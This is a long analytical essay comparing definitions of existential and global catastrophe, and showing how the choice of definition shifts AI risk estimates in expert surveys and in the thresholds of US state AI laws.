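The only consistent ranking that meets all three requirements is by number of options. The sets {a} and {b} are equal by the first requirement. If we add c to both, {a, c} and {b, c} are equal by the third, and swapping one option at a time in this way shows that all pairs are equal. The second requirement ranks {a, b} above {a}. Adding c to both puts {a, b, c} above {a, c}, so a set of three ranks above a set of two. The same steps work for sets of any size.

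The resulting ranking is no use for identifying catastrophes, even though each requirement looks harmless. A humanity that could choose only among three permanent tyrannies would rank above one certain to have a single good future. The first requirement alone implies that a locked-in paradise is no better than extinction, since each leaves one future. This is absurd as a guide to which events people should try to prevent, though it might be acceptable as a claim about freedom of choice.

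Counting options also requires a rule for telling them apart. If the three tyrannies differ only in the colour of their flags, most people would count them as one option, but only because they think flags matter less than freedom. An analyst who refuses to make such value judgements has to count every physical difference as a separate option, and the objection to Dewey's proposal then applies.

Under a more cautious method, humanity has lost options only when its new set of options is part of its old one. This method ranks three tyrannies neither above nor below one good future, because neither set contains the other. It can identify a loss but not its size, and a definition of existential catastrophe needs to distinguish enormous losses from trivial ones.

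### When an option is lost

Greaves aimed her two objections at "potential" understood as the value of the best future still possible, but they are also relevant to definitions based on sets of options. If a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity after extinction, extinction does not make any future strictly impossible. A good reply is that nobody can choose a quantum fluctuation, so a future that depends on one is not an option. Ord seems to have this in mind when he says that extinction leaves one future because human choices have ended.

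Her other case, the world dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling, is harder to answer. People can still choose to rebel, and they might succeed. Strictly speaking, the takeover has not removed the free futures from the set, so it does not qualify as an existential catastrophe. But Ord clearly wants to count it as one. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes him as including cases "where there remains some remote chance of recovery".

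Greaves considers the reply that only realistic possibilities count. She points out that, for this purpose, a possibility must be realistic because of its probability. She thinks the natural next step is to use expected value, which would bring back all the value judgements that the option-based definition was meant to avoid.

A defender could stop before that step and use only probabilities, for instance by treating any future with less than a 5% chance as closed. But any future is less than 5% likely if we describe it in enough detail, so the analyst has to group futures into broad kinds, and the verdict depends on the grouping. The takeover closes off the free futures if the groups are "free" and "unfree", because the probability of a free future has dropped to 1%, but it may close off nothing if the groups are "humanity survives the next thousand years" and "humanity dies out sooner".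 An analyst who chooses the first grouping does so because they think freedom matters.

The definition must also specify whose options count. Ord writes that if we steer humanity to safety, we will have time to think, and Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" is. The dictators could restore freedom tomorrow, so humanity as a whole still has that option even though almost every individual has lost it. Counting individuals' options would capture that loss, but individuals also lose options under ordinary laws, so the analyst would need to say which losses are serious.

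### Which options are worth keeping

Cremer and Kemp object that the appeal to open options is less neutral than it sounds. If Ord wants humanity to reach safety without closing off any futures, they argue, he presumably means only morally valuable ones, because the idea of existential risk assumes that people should avoid some futures, such as dystopias. Recognising a dystopia requires a judgement about what is morally valuable, so their complaint about the order of Ord's plan still applies.

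This is an accurate reading of Ord. He writes in *The Precipice* that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and Convergence Analysis interprets his "potential" as the potential to bring about "morally valuable outcomes".

Dropping Ord's evaluative words and counting every option, good or bad, to avoid the objection creates another problem, because much of what people do to reduce existential risk removes options. Making nuclear war permanently impossible would close off every future that contains one. Making slavery permanently impossible would also be an irreversible loss of options. Abolishing nuclear war plausibly protects many more futures than it removes, but this defence relies on the same kind of count that caused difficulty above. The defence is much less convincing for slavery. People would welcome its permanent end because slavery is evil, whatever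 the effect on the number of futures.

Cremer and Kemp suggest that it would be easier to start by listing the dystopias that most theories of value would reject than by trying to agree on humanity's potential. An option-based definition could borrow such a list and count only events that confine humanity to the futures on it. This would cover a permanent tyranny and require much less agreement than a full ranking of futures. It would leave out the comfortable low-technology society, which people disagree about. The definition would then depend partly on value judgements, but readers could see them in the list.

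### Irreversibility as a warning

Another way to defend the approach is to use irreversibility as a warning rather than as a definition of catastrophe. An analyst would report that a decision might permanently close off certain futures, describe them, and let others judge whether the loss mattered. Most of this work is descriptive, so experts with opposed ideals could agree on how likely it is that anyone could undo a decision, how long that would take and what it would cost.

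Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to her in correspondence that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, possibly because some scientific settings discourage evaluative language. She does not think such a definition is clearly better for discussion than an evaluative one. With a descriptive definition, people with different values would agree about which events were existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they were, while with an evaluative one they would agree about the badness but disagree about which events qualified. She may be right about discussion among philosophers, but an analyst who has to produce an estimate that others can check has a reason to prefer the descriptive definition.

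She also points out that people who replace an evaluative term with a descriptive one choose a term they believe will cover the important cases. People with other beliefs may find that it covers the wrong ones. "Irreversible" covers far too many. Greaves gives the example of someone who skips a party and so may lose for ever the future in which they meet a lifelong partner there. Every death and every forgotten language is irreversible too. A useful warning would need limits, for example that the change must affect most of humanity and last at least a thousand years. Those limits are judgements about what is worth reporting, but anyone can apply them once they are stated.

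The permanent abolition of slavery would still trigger the warning. This flaw would make a definition of catastrophe unusable, because the estimated probability of catastrophe would rise whenever abolition became more likely. It is tolerable in a warning, because someone can review the case, see that nobody should want the lost futures, and go ahead with abolition.

The warning stops being neutral if it comes with a rule to wait whenever a decision is irreversible. Waiting also has permanent effects, as in Bostrom's example of the eighty-year transition, which almost everyone alive today would die too early to see. To avoid favouring delay, the analyst must also report the permanent effects of inaction. A government setting the pace of research would then learn that faster research may produce technologies that nobody can uninvent, and that with slower research some people will die of diseases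 that faster research would have cured in time. It would still have to decide which loss was worse.

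## Definitions based on deaths and extinction

Deaths are easier to count than lost futures, and people who disagree about what makes a future good can usually agree on whether someone has died. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) starts from this point in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on existential risk. He acknowledges that the usual definition also covers permanent collapse and dystopia, but limits his review as far as possible to the "simpler question" of what could kill everyone and how likely that is.

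The simpler question has the advantage that the past provides some evidence about it. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2019 estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any given year, based on the long survival of the genus *Homo*. No comparable record exists for the loss of humanity's potential. But even this estimate depends on who counts as human. It describes the risk to the whole genus, which has survived although every species in it except ours has died out. *Homo sapiens* has a much shorter record, which supports only a weaker upper bound on the risk.

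### Refining "extinction"

Greaves starts with the simplest definition, that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. She amends it until it reads "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

The word "premature" also appears in Bostrom's definition, so Lenman's doubts about humanity's natural lifespan apply to it. The word causes few problems in practice, because an analyst estimating risk over the next hundred years can treat any extinction in that period as premature. Only people who would welcome an early end to humanity are likely to object.

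Greaves makes a bigger change by replacing "the human species" with "intelligent, sentient life", which allows for acceptable successors such as sentient machines. She thinks the loss of humanity would be worse than the loss of another species because humans have a greater capacity for well-being than most other animals, and because their intelligence has let them raise their numbers and living standards and might one day let them settle other planets. On this account, a successor with the same capacities would preserve what matters. Someone who values human beings because God made them, or because they are our own kind, has no reason to accept the substitution.

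The change also makes the definition harder to apply. A biologist could in principle establish that the last *Homo sapiens* had died, but there is no agreed test for whether a machine is sentient. If a pandemic killed everyone and left no machines behind, the plain and refined definitions would give the same answer. If something replaced us, they could give different answers, and an analyst using the refined definition would first have to settle a dispute about the nature of minds.

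"Earth-originating" is less demanding. Greaves first considers "on Earth", but rejects it because people who had moved to other planets before Earth became uninhabitable would not be extinct. She also wants a definition under which an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for our disappearance. Her reasons are evaluative, since she holds that location has no moral importance in itself. But where a form of life came from is a matter of fact on which people with different values could agree.

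### What "humanity" means

The plain definition also leaves open what "humanity" is. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, begins with the dictionary definition, which is all living human beings taken together. On that view, humanity dies out with the last human. She then uses several imagined cases to argue that most people who worry about extinction want to preserve something more.

In one case, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive and have children but cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science. In a third, every human life is wretched, and in a fourth, people have uploaded their minds to machines and no biological humans remain. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and she concludes that humanity has ended in all four cases. The table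 compares her conclusions with those that follow from the other two definitions.

| Case | Has the last *Homo sapiens* died? | Is it extinction on Greaves's refined definition? | Is it extinction for Finneron-Burns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two survivors who cannot rebuild | No | Not yet | Yes |
| A virus destroys reason | No | Yes, because no intelligent life is left | Yes |
| Every life is wretched | No | No | Yes |
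| Uploaded minds replace people | Yes | No, if the uploads are sentient | Yes |

All three definitions are meant to capture extinction, but no two columns match. People also disagree about what to do in the case in the bottom row. Finneron-Burns cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argued that if artificial beings would live much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction and give them the resources. On Greaves's refined definition, carrying out Shiller's plan would not be an existential catastrophe, provided the artificial beings were intelligent and sentient. For Finneron-Burns, it would be no better than any other way of dying out.

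She accepts that such machines might do science, create culture and enjoy their existence. To explain why human bodies still matter, she borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. Whether humans or machines write the symphonies may not matter from the point of view of the universe, but we feel kinship with our own species and may reasonably care. This argument openly appeals to partiality, and it will persuade people who share the feeling.

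Her definition is a problem for risk analysis because, in the world of wretched lives, an analyst would have to report that humanity was extinct even if billions of people were alive, working and raising children. Most readers of an estimate of "extinction risk" would not guess that it included this. By adding flourishing to the meaning of "humanity", Finneron-Burns turns extinction into something close to a potential-based concept, with all the disagreements about what flourishing is. She says openly that her definition should reflect what we value in people. That makes sense for explaining why extinction would be bad, but less sense for defining a term that people with different values can apply in the same way.

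The case of the two survivors is easier to accommodate. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes an extinction-level catastrophe as one that kills virtually everyone and leaves any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Someone drafting a definition could go slightly further and count humanity as extinct once the remaining population was too small to recover. Finneron-Burns compares asking how many humans make up humanity to asking how many trees make a forest. For this purpose, genetics and ecology can provide an estimate, however uncertain, without any judgement about whether the survivors' lives are worthwhile.

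### A tenth of humanity

Many disasters that killed billions of people would leave enough survivors to rebuild, so researchers also need a threshold below extinction. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) define global catastrophic risk as the risk of "a catastrophic loss of life and well-being on a global scale". They offer the death of 10% of the current population as a "non-prescriptive anchoring point". They avoid the term "existential risk" because, they argue, defining it requires judging how bad other outcomes are compared with extinction.

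"Non-prescriptive" means that the 10% figure indicates a rough scale and is not a cut-off. This lets Arnscheidt and colleagues include an event that killed everyone in Europe, which a strict 10% rule would exclude because Europe has about 745 million inhabitants, or 9% of the world's population. But two teams that treat the figure as a guide may classify a borderline case differently, and their values may also influence how they interpret "catastrophic" and "well-being".

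An analyst who wants a strict rule has to specify more than a percentage. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so 10% is 820 million. Roughly 60 million people die in an ordinary year, which means that the world reaches 820 million deaths in less than fourteen years with no catastrophe at all. The rule must therefore refer to excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond those that would have happened anyway, and to a fixed period. An event qualifies if

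(D − B) / P ≥ 0.10

where D is the number of deaths in the period, B is the number expected without the event, and P is the population at the start.

Whether an event qualifies can depend on the period over which deaths are counted. Suppose a series of famines doubles the world's death rate, adding 60 million deaths a year. After five years the excess is 300 million, or 3.7% of the population, which is too few to qualify. The famines would qualify after fourteen years, when the excess reaches 840 million. To qualify within a single year, an event would need to raise that year's deaths to almost fifteen times the normal number.

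A very long period creates the opposite problem. If a war killed 820 million people tomorrow, most of them would have died within a century anyway, so the excess deaths measured over the whole century would be close to zero. The excess could even be negative, because the children the victims would have had would not be born and so could not die in that period. A period of one or two decades avoids both problems reasonably well, since it is long enough to include a famine that follows a war.

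B, the baseline, is more contentious. Common estimates attribute several million deaths a year to air pollution. These deaths are already among the 60 million, so an analyst who uses the current death rate as the baseline finds no excess deaths. Compared with a world of clean air, there are several million excess deaths every year. The current death rate is a sensible baseline for studying a possible nuclear war, but using it for every purpose treats existing causes of death as normal. Someone who considers an avoidable death toll a catastrophe would reject that baseline.

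Deaths can be hard to predict even when the definition is precise. Arnscheidt and colleagues criticise early work in the field for equating a risk with a hazard, such as an asteroid, and neglecting how society would respond to it. In a nuclear war, for example, most of the victims could die in the famine that follows when smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one team's estimate that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. Another team expects much less smoke and milder effects. The two teams could therefore disagree about whether a given war would pass the threshold, even if they agreed on how to count deaths.

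Researchers also disagree about the 10% threshold. Some have used 25%, and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Bostrom and Ćirković suggested a far lower threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 17 million and 100 million people, or about 1–5% of the world's population, so it was a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's figure but not by the 10% rule. A fixed number of deaths also becomes easier to reach as the population grows, whereas a percentage does not. Which measure to use depends on what a person values. Someone who thinks every death matters equally, however many other people are alive, has a reason to prefer the fixed number, while someone worried about whether civilisation can recover has a reason to prefer the percentage.

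### Thresholds in state AI laws

Several US states have written death thresholds into laws on artificial intelligence, and their figures are far lower. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and the database AGORA reproduces its text as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate publishes, contains almost the same definition. In both laws, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model, meaning one trained with a very large amount of computing power, will materially contribute to one of these harms in a single incident:

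- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, the act must be a cyberattack or something that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Under New York's law, a fall in the value of shares does not count as a loss of property.

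Neither law defines existential risk. The states' threshold would be met by 51 deaths, and a tenth of humanity is about 16 million times that number. The low threshold suits the laws' purpose, which is to make large developers publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. A legislator can think a company should plan for an incident that kills 51 people without believing that such an incident would threaten humanity.

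Although the thresholds are numerical, they rest on several judgements about which harms matter. A serious injury counts as much as a death. Casualties and property damage are not combined, so an incident that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property falls short, while one that seriously injures 51 people and damages nothing qualifies. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a thousand unrelated poisonings that each killed one person with a model's help would not meet the death threshold. Both laws also exclude lawful activity of the federal government. The states may have had good legal reasons for this exclusion, but it means that counting victims is not enough to apply the definition.

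New York's bill originally set the bar for "critical harm" at 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or property damage of $1 billion or more, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act into line with California's, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an article from the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

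Illinois will apply a similar law from the same day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definition of catastrophic risk as "virtually identical" to the other two, and the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly contains the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. New York could halve its threshold to match the other states because legislators can adjust a number by any amount. Three legislatures would find it much harder to agree on an account of flourishing.

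### Disputes over how to count deaths

People who agree that deaths are what matters have sometimes still disagreed about how to measure them. In an example usually credited to the psychologist Paul Slovic, American coal mining became much safer between 1950 and 1970 when measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous when measured by accidental deaths per worker. Both measures used the same deaths, but they gave different results because mines were producing more coal with fewer workers.

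Invented figures show how this can happen.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Miners | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Coal (million tons) | 100 | 110 |
| Accidental deaths | 100 | 55 |
| Deaths per million tons | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Deaths per thousand miners | 1.0 | 1.1 |

A government that needs a certain amount of coal would judge from deaths per ton that the industry had become safer, while a union official would judge from deaths per miner that the job had become more dangerous. They would be answering different questions, and the accident records cannot show which matters more. The same problem arises in choosing between a fixed death toll and a percentage of humanity.

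In some analyses of air-pollution policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency tried assigning a lower value to saving the lives of people over 70, usually reported as 37% lower. The rationale was that an 80-year-old who dies of pollution loses fewer years of life than a 20-year-old does. But many people took the adjustment as an official statement that older citizens were worth less, and opponents called it the "senior death discount". In 2003, after protests, the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, announced that it would not use the adjustment in its decisions.

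The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, had faced a similar problem with its 1995 report. Economists had to put a price on deaths to express the worldwide damage from climate change in money. They based it on what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying, and because poor people can pay less, they valued a death in a rich country at ten or more times a death in a poor one. Delegates from developing countries objected, and governments approved a summary acknowledging that there was no consensus on how to value lives across countries.

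The economists could say they had measured spending power rather than human worth, but the weights still affected the conclusion. If climate change killed 100,000 people in poor countries and 10,000 in rich ones, weighting each death in a rich country ten times as heavily would make the two losses equal, even though ten times as many people had died in poor countries.

Both disputes were about how much weight to give each death, not about the number of deaths. A plain count weights all deaths equally, which is broadly what the critics wanted in each case. That is probably the easiest position to defend in public, but it is still a moral position, and it treats the death of a child as no worse than the death of someone with a week to live. A definition based on extinction avoids the issue because everyone dies, whatever the weights, but any lower threshold requires a choice about how to weight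 deaths.

### What death counts leave out

The difference between extinction and near-extinction is hard to express as a number of deaths. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. With today's population, the second war would kill 82 million more people than the first, an increase of only about 1%. Parfit thought the gap between these two wars was much greater than the gap between peace and the first war, because the second would leave nobody to rebuild. Finneron-Burns quotes his account of people for whom the worst thing about extinction is that it would prevent future achievements in science, art and moral progress. A death toll does not include these losses, so a mortality-based definition meant to reflect them has to treat extinction as a separate category.

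Humanity could also die out without any excess deaths. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions that a disease could in principle threaten extinction by making almost everyone infertile. If it made everyone infertile and had no other effect, people would live out their normal lives, deaths would not exceed the expected level, and nobody would be left within about a century. A definition based on extinction would count this as a catastrophe, but one based on excess deaths would not.

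Greaves describes a case that neither measure would count, in which extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support but doesn't bring human extinction any closer. If the population shrinks because people have fewer children, there may be few excess deaths, yet far fewer people will ever live. Whether that is a great loss depends on whether it is bad for possible people never to exist, which philosophers still dispute. Both measures also leave out the permanent dictatorship, though people disagree much less about how bad that would be.

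Global totals can also hide what happens to particular peoples. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. The catastrophe was nearly total for those societies, but whether it would pass a 10% global threshold depends on how many people lived on other continents and whether the analyst chooses a period long enough to cover successive epidemics. ÓhÉigeartaigh also reports a broader criticism that researchers who concentrate on human extinction may divert attention from disasters that marginalised and indigenous peoples are already suffering.

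Defenders of a narrow measure can reply that an analyst could publish it alongside others, giving the probability of extinction, the expected number of excess deaths, and separate estimates for permanent tyranny and unrecoverable collapse. Readers with different values could then find the figures they cared about. Arnscheidt and colleagues already name extinction risk and collapse risk separately. Greaves has some sympathy for people who dislike using the word "existential" for events that do not end anyone's existence, although she thinks the wider class of catastrophes would then need its own name.

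If an analyst reports separate figures for different effects, a government still has to weigh them against each other. Finneron-Burns gives the example of cutting consumption to limit climate change, which might make extinction less likely but leave people alive today worse off.

The reply is also more convincing for researchers than for institutions with a fixed mandate. Researchers can add a line to a table whenever they think something is missing. Officials working under a law that defines existential risk as human extinction, as the US federal statute does, may have no duty to estimate the chance of a permanent dictatorship. Readers of their assessment could easily mistake the missing estimate for a finding that the risk is small.

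## How the choice of definition changes risk estimates

Two officials can agree on what might happen and how likely it is, yet report different levels of existential risk because they count different outcomes as existential catastrophes. The table applies the four kinds of definition to five possible futures, with "Yes" marking each future that counts. Only the asteroid counts under all four.

| Scenario | Potential-based | Expected-value | Option-based | Mortality-based |
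|---|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A pandemic kills 15% of people, then civilisation recovers | No | No | No | Disputed |
| A permanent dictatorship kills few people | Yes, on most views of what is good | Yes, on most views of what is good | Disputed | No |
| Humanity settles for good into a low-technology society | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No |
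| Thriving artificial descendants replace humans | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

The pandemic would kill about 1.2 billion people. That passes a threshold of 10% of humanity but not the 25% that some researchers have used, and it is far from extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise distinguishes extinction from an AI catastrophe that kills billions but leaves survivors. The other three definitions exclude the pandemic because humanity recovers. Even someone who values only the people now alive would put the loss at roughly 15% of the loss from extinction, well short of "a large fraction".

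Whether a global dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe is disputed under option-based definitions, because ordinary people lose options that the dictators, who are also part of humanity, keep.

For the low-technology society, the answers in the potential-based and expected-value columns depend on how much of what matters requires advanced technology. The option-based answer depends on why the society lasts. Many futures would be closed if earlier generations had used up the accessible metals and fuels, but none would be if people could industrialise again whenever they liked and each generation chose not to. The mortality-based answer is "no" for the next century but could change over longer periods, because a society without rockets can't deflect an asteroid. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated an upper bound on natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, which would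 allow up to a 68% chance of extinction over a million years.

Analysts disagree about replacement by artificial descendants under every definition, mainly because they differ on whether the descendants can take humanity's place. Expected value might fall to almost nothing or rise, depending on whether the analyst counts the descendants' welfare. Humans would have no options left, but the descendants might have far more than we do now.

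Mortality-based definitions also give different results for this case. It counts as extinction under the plain definition, but not under Greaves's refined one if the descendants are intelligent and sentient. Under a 10% threshold, the result depends on whether the change kills people or they stop having children.

### Surveys of experts since 2024

Surveys about AI often combine several of these outcomes in one question. For any single forecaster, the parts have to add up:

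P(extinction or disempowerment) = P(extinction) + P(disempowerment without extinction)

A wider outcome that includes extinction cannot be less likely than extinction alone over the same period and under the same conditions. The definition may therefore explain a higher estimate for the wider outcome, but a higher estimate for the narrower one must have another cause.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its methods *FAQ*. It published the fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, leaving 1,580 people after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

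Respondents to the general question estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

Portfolio warns that these estimates cover disempowerment as well as extinction. A respondent who answers 10% might be thinking of a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of disempowerment, or the reverse. The word "similarly" also leaves each respondent to judge which losses of power would be as severe as extinction.

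It's also unclear whether the question covers a permanent dictatorship run by a few people with the help of AI. Almost everyone would have lost power, but the human species, which includes the dictators, arguably would not have. Whether respondents counted this outcome could affect the total a great deal, because around 70% of them had substantial or extreme concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations in the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. These are levels of concern, not probabilities, so they don't show how much the 10% would rise if everyone counted tyranny.

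The Forecasting Research Institute defines its outcomes more narrowly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science, includes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

One of the panel's first questions, in the summer of 2025, was about AI's overall effect on society by 2040, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* revisits. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century". This is a forecast of how large the effect will be, not whether it will be good, so nobody can turn it into a probability of existential catastrophe.

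In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about catastrophes directly. Its main threshold was the death within five years of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start. Some questions specified how fast AI would progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI still assists human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

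| Outcome | Deadline | AI progress | Median expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | Not specified | 62% |
| AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people | 2050 | Slow | 1% |
| The same | 2050 | Rapid | 5% |
| The same | 2100 | Slow | 2% |
| The same | 2100 | Rapid | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause that kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | Rapid | 15% |

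The top three rows have the same deadline, but the estimate falls from 62% in the first to between 1% and 5% in the other two. Most of that difference must come from the size of the event, since 50 deaths is far fewer than a tenth of humanity. The fivefold difference between slow and rapid progress comes from the conditions the experts had to assume rather than from the definition.

It is still unclear whether deaths from ordinary causes count towards the 10% threshold. About 300 million people, or 3.7% of the world's population, die of such causes in five years. If those deaths count, a catastrophe would need to kill only about 520 million more people to reach the threshold, rather than 820 million.

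By coincidence, the AI Impacts survey and the Institute's rapid scenario both produced a median of 10%. An article could truthfully report that two groups of experts put the risk from AI at 10%, even though the groups were estimating the risk of different events. If AI helped someone create the pandemic in the first table, it would count for the Institute but not for AI Impacts, because humanity recovers. A permanent takeover by machines that killed few people would count only for AI Impacts.

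The Institute asked about political change separately. In the rapid scenario, the median expert estimated a 25% chance that at least four of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, compared with two today. That outcome is much less extreme than a permanent world dictatorship, since other countries would remain free and the four might democratise later. Neither survey includes an estimate of the probability of such a dictatorship.

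A lower threshold produced much higher figures in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A "catastrophic" outcome could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The summary in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* adds a third possibility, "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", which experts would have to interpret for themselves. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk in a Delphi study, a survey that runs over several rounds to refine a group's judgement. They gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if people carried on as usual, and five still exceeded 10% if people took practical precautions.

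The Institute's median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a probability of 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. The Delphi experts may have been far more pessimistic, but that can't be inferred from the two groups' figures, because they defined "catastrophe" differently, even though their forecasts covered almost the same period. A million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity, and an expensive enough accident would qualify under the Delphi definition without killing anyone.

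### How the outcome changes the disagreement

The Institute had separated catastrophe from extinction in its earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results it published in 2023. Experts and superforecasters estimated various risks, including those from AI, and had incentives to persuade one another. Longterm Wiki summarises the results for catastrophe and extinction by 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
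|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% | 6 |

Both experts and superforecasters gave extinction a lower probability than catastrophe, as consistent forecasters should. The choice of outcome also changed how far apart the two groups appeared. Experts thought catastrophe about twice as likely as superforecasters did, and extinction six times as likely. In percentage points, however, the gap was smaller for extinction (5 points) than for catastrophe (11 points). Someone who wanted to show that the groups roughly agreed, or that they didn't, could therefore choose a figure to support either claim.

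The results also suggest that superforecasters and experts disagreed partly about how likely a catastrophe was to cause extinction. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction was a ninth of their median for catastrophe, while the experts' was nearly a third. Medians can't show exactly what any individual believed, but superforecasters seem to have been more confident that some people would survive. Debate did little to close the gap, since few participants changed their estimates.

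### When the answers are unstable

The results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey are harder to explain by differences in definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart et al., 2024) reports responses from 2,778 researchers. The general question about extinction or disempowerment had the same wording as in the later survey, and its median was 5%. Another version asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. This outcome is narrower, because AI could also cause extinction by following a malicious person's instructions. Yet the median was higher, at 10%.

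Different researchers answered the two versions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But random groups of similar people should not, on average, rate the narrower outcome as more likely. One plausible explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. A policymaker who took the figures literally would conclude that losing control of AI is twice as dangerous as AI in general.

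Medians can also exaggerate small changes if many people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so opinion probably moved less than the medians suggest. Neither average shows how widely researchers disagreed. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of the 2023 answers ran from 0% to 70%.

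AI Impacts' 2023 survey also included an openly evaluative question about how good or bad advanced AI would be for humans. Mantic (2024) reproduces the wording, in which respondents divided 100% among five kinds of outcome, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". IFLScience quotes the finding that only 38% of respondents gave the "extremely bad" category at least a 10% chance, while between 41% and 51% gave extinction or disempowerment more than 10%. This is surprising because extinction was only an example of an extremely bad outcome, so the category might seem at least as wide as extinction or disempowerment.

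Values could explain some of this difference. A respondent who thinks people might live well after machines took control could count that future as severe disempowerment but not as extremely bad for humans. The question format could also explain it, because people who have to divide 100% among five categories may assign some probability to each, leaving less for the worst one. The published percentages don't distinguish between these explanations, but an interviewer could do so by asking the same respondents whether disempowerment would necessarily be bad.

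The response format alone can change risk estimates enormously. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a survey in which some people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, while others gave it as odds of 1 in some number. The median was 5% among those who gave percentages and roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, among those who gave odds. Both groups were asked about the same outcome and deadline, so differing definitions of existential risk cannot explain the gap.

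Forecasts of when AI will reach human level are similarly unstable. Portfolio reports that researchers in the 2024 survey saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect the same chance of every occupation being automated until 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second milestone should take another 56 years. AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys.

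The choice of respondents also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University with nearly the same wording as AI Impacts' general question. The average answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2% in 2023. Any of three differences might have raised the figure: the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, more than two years had passed, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

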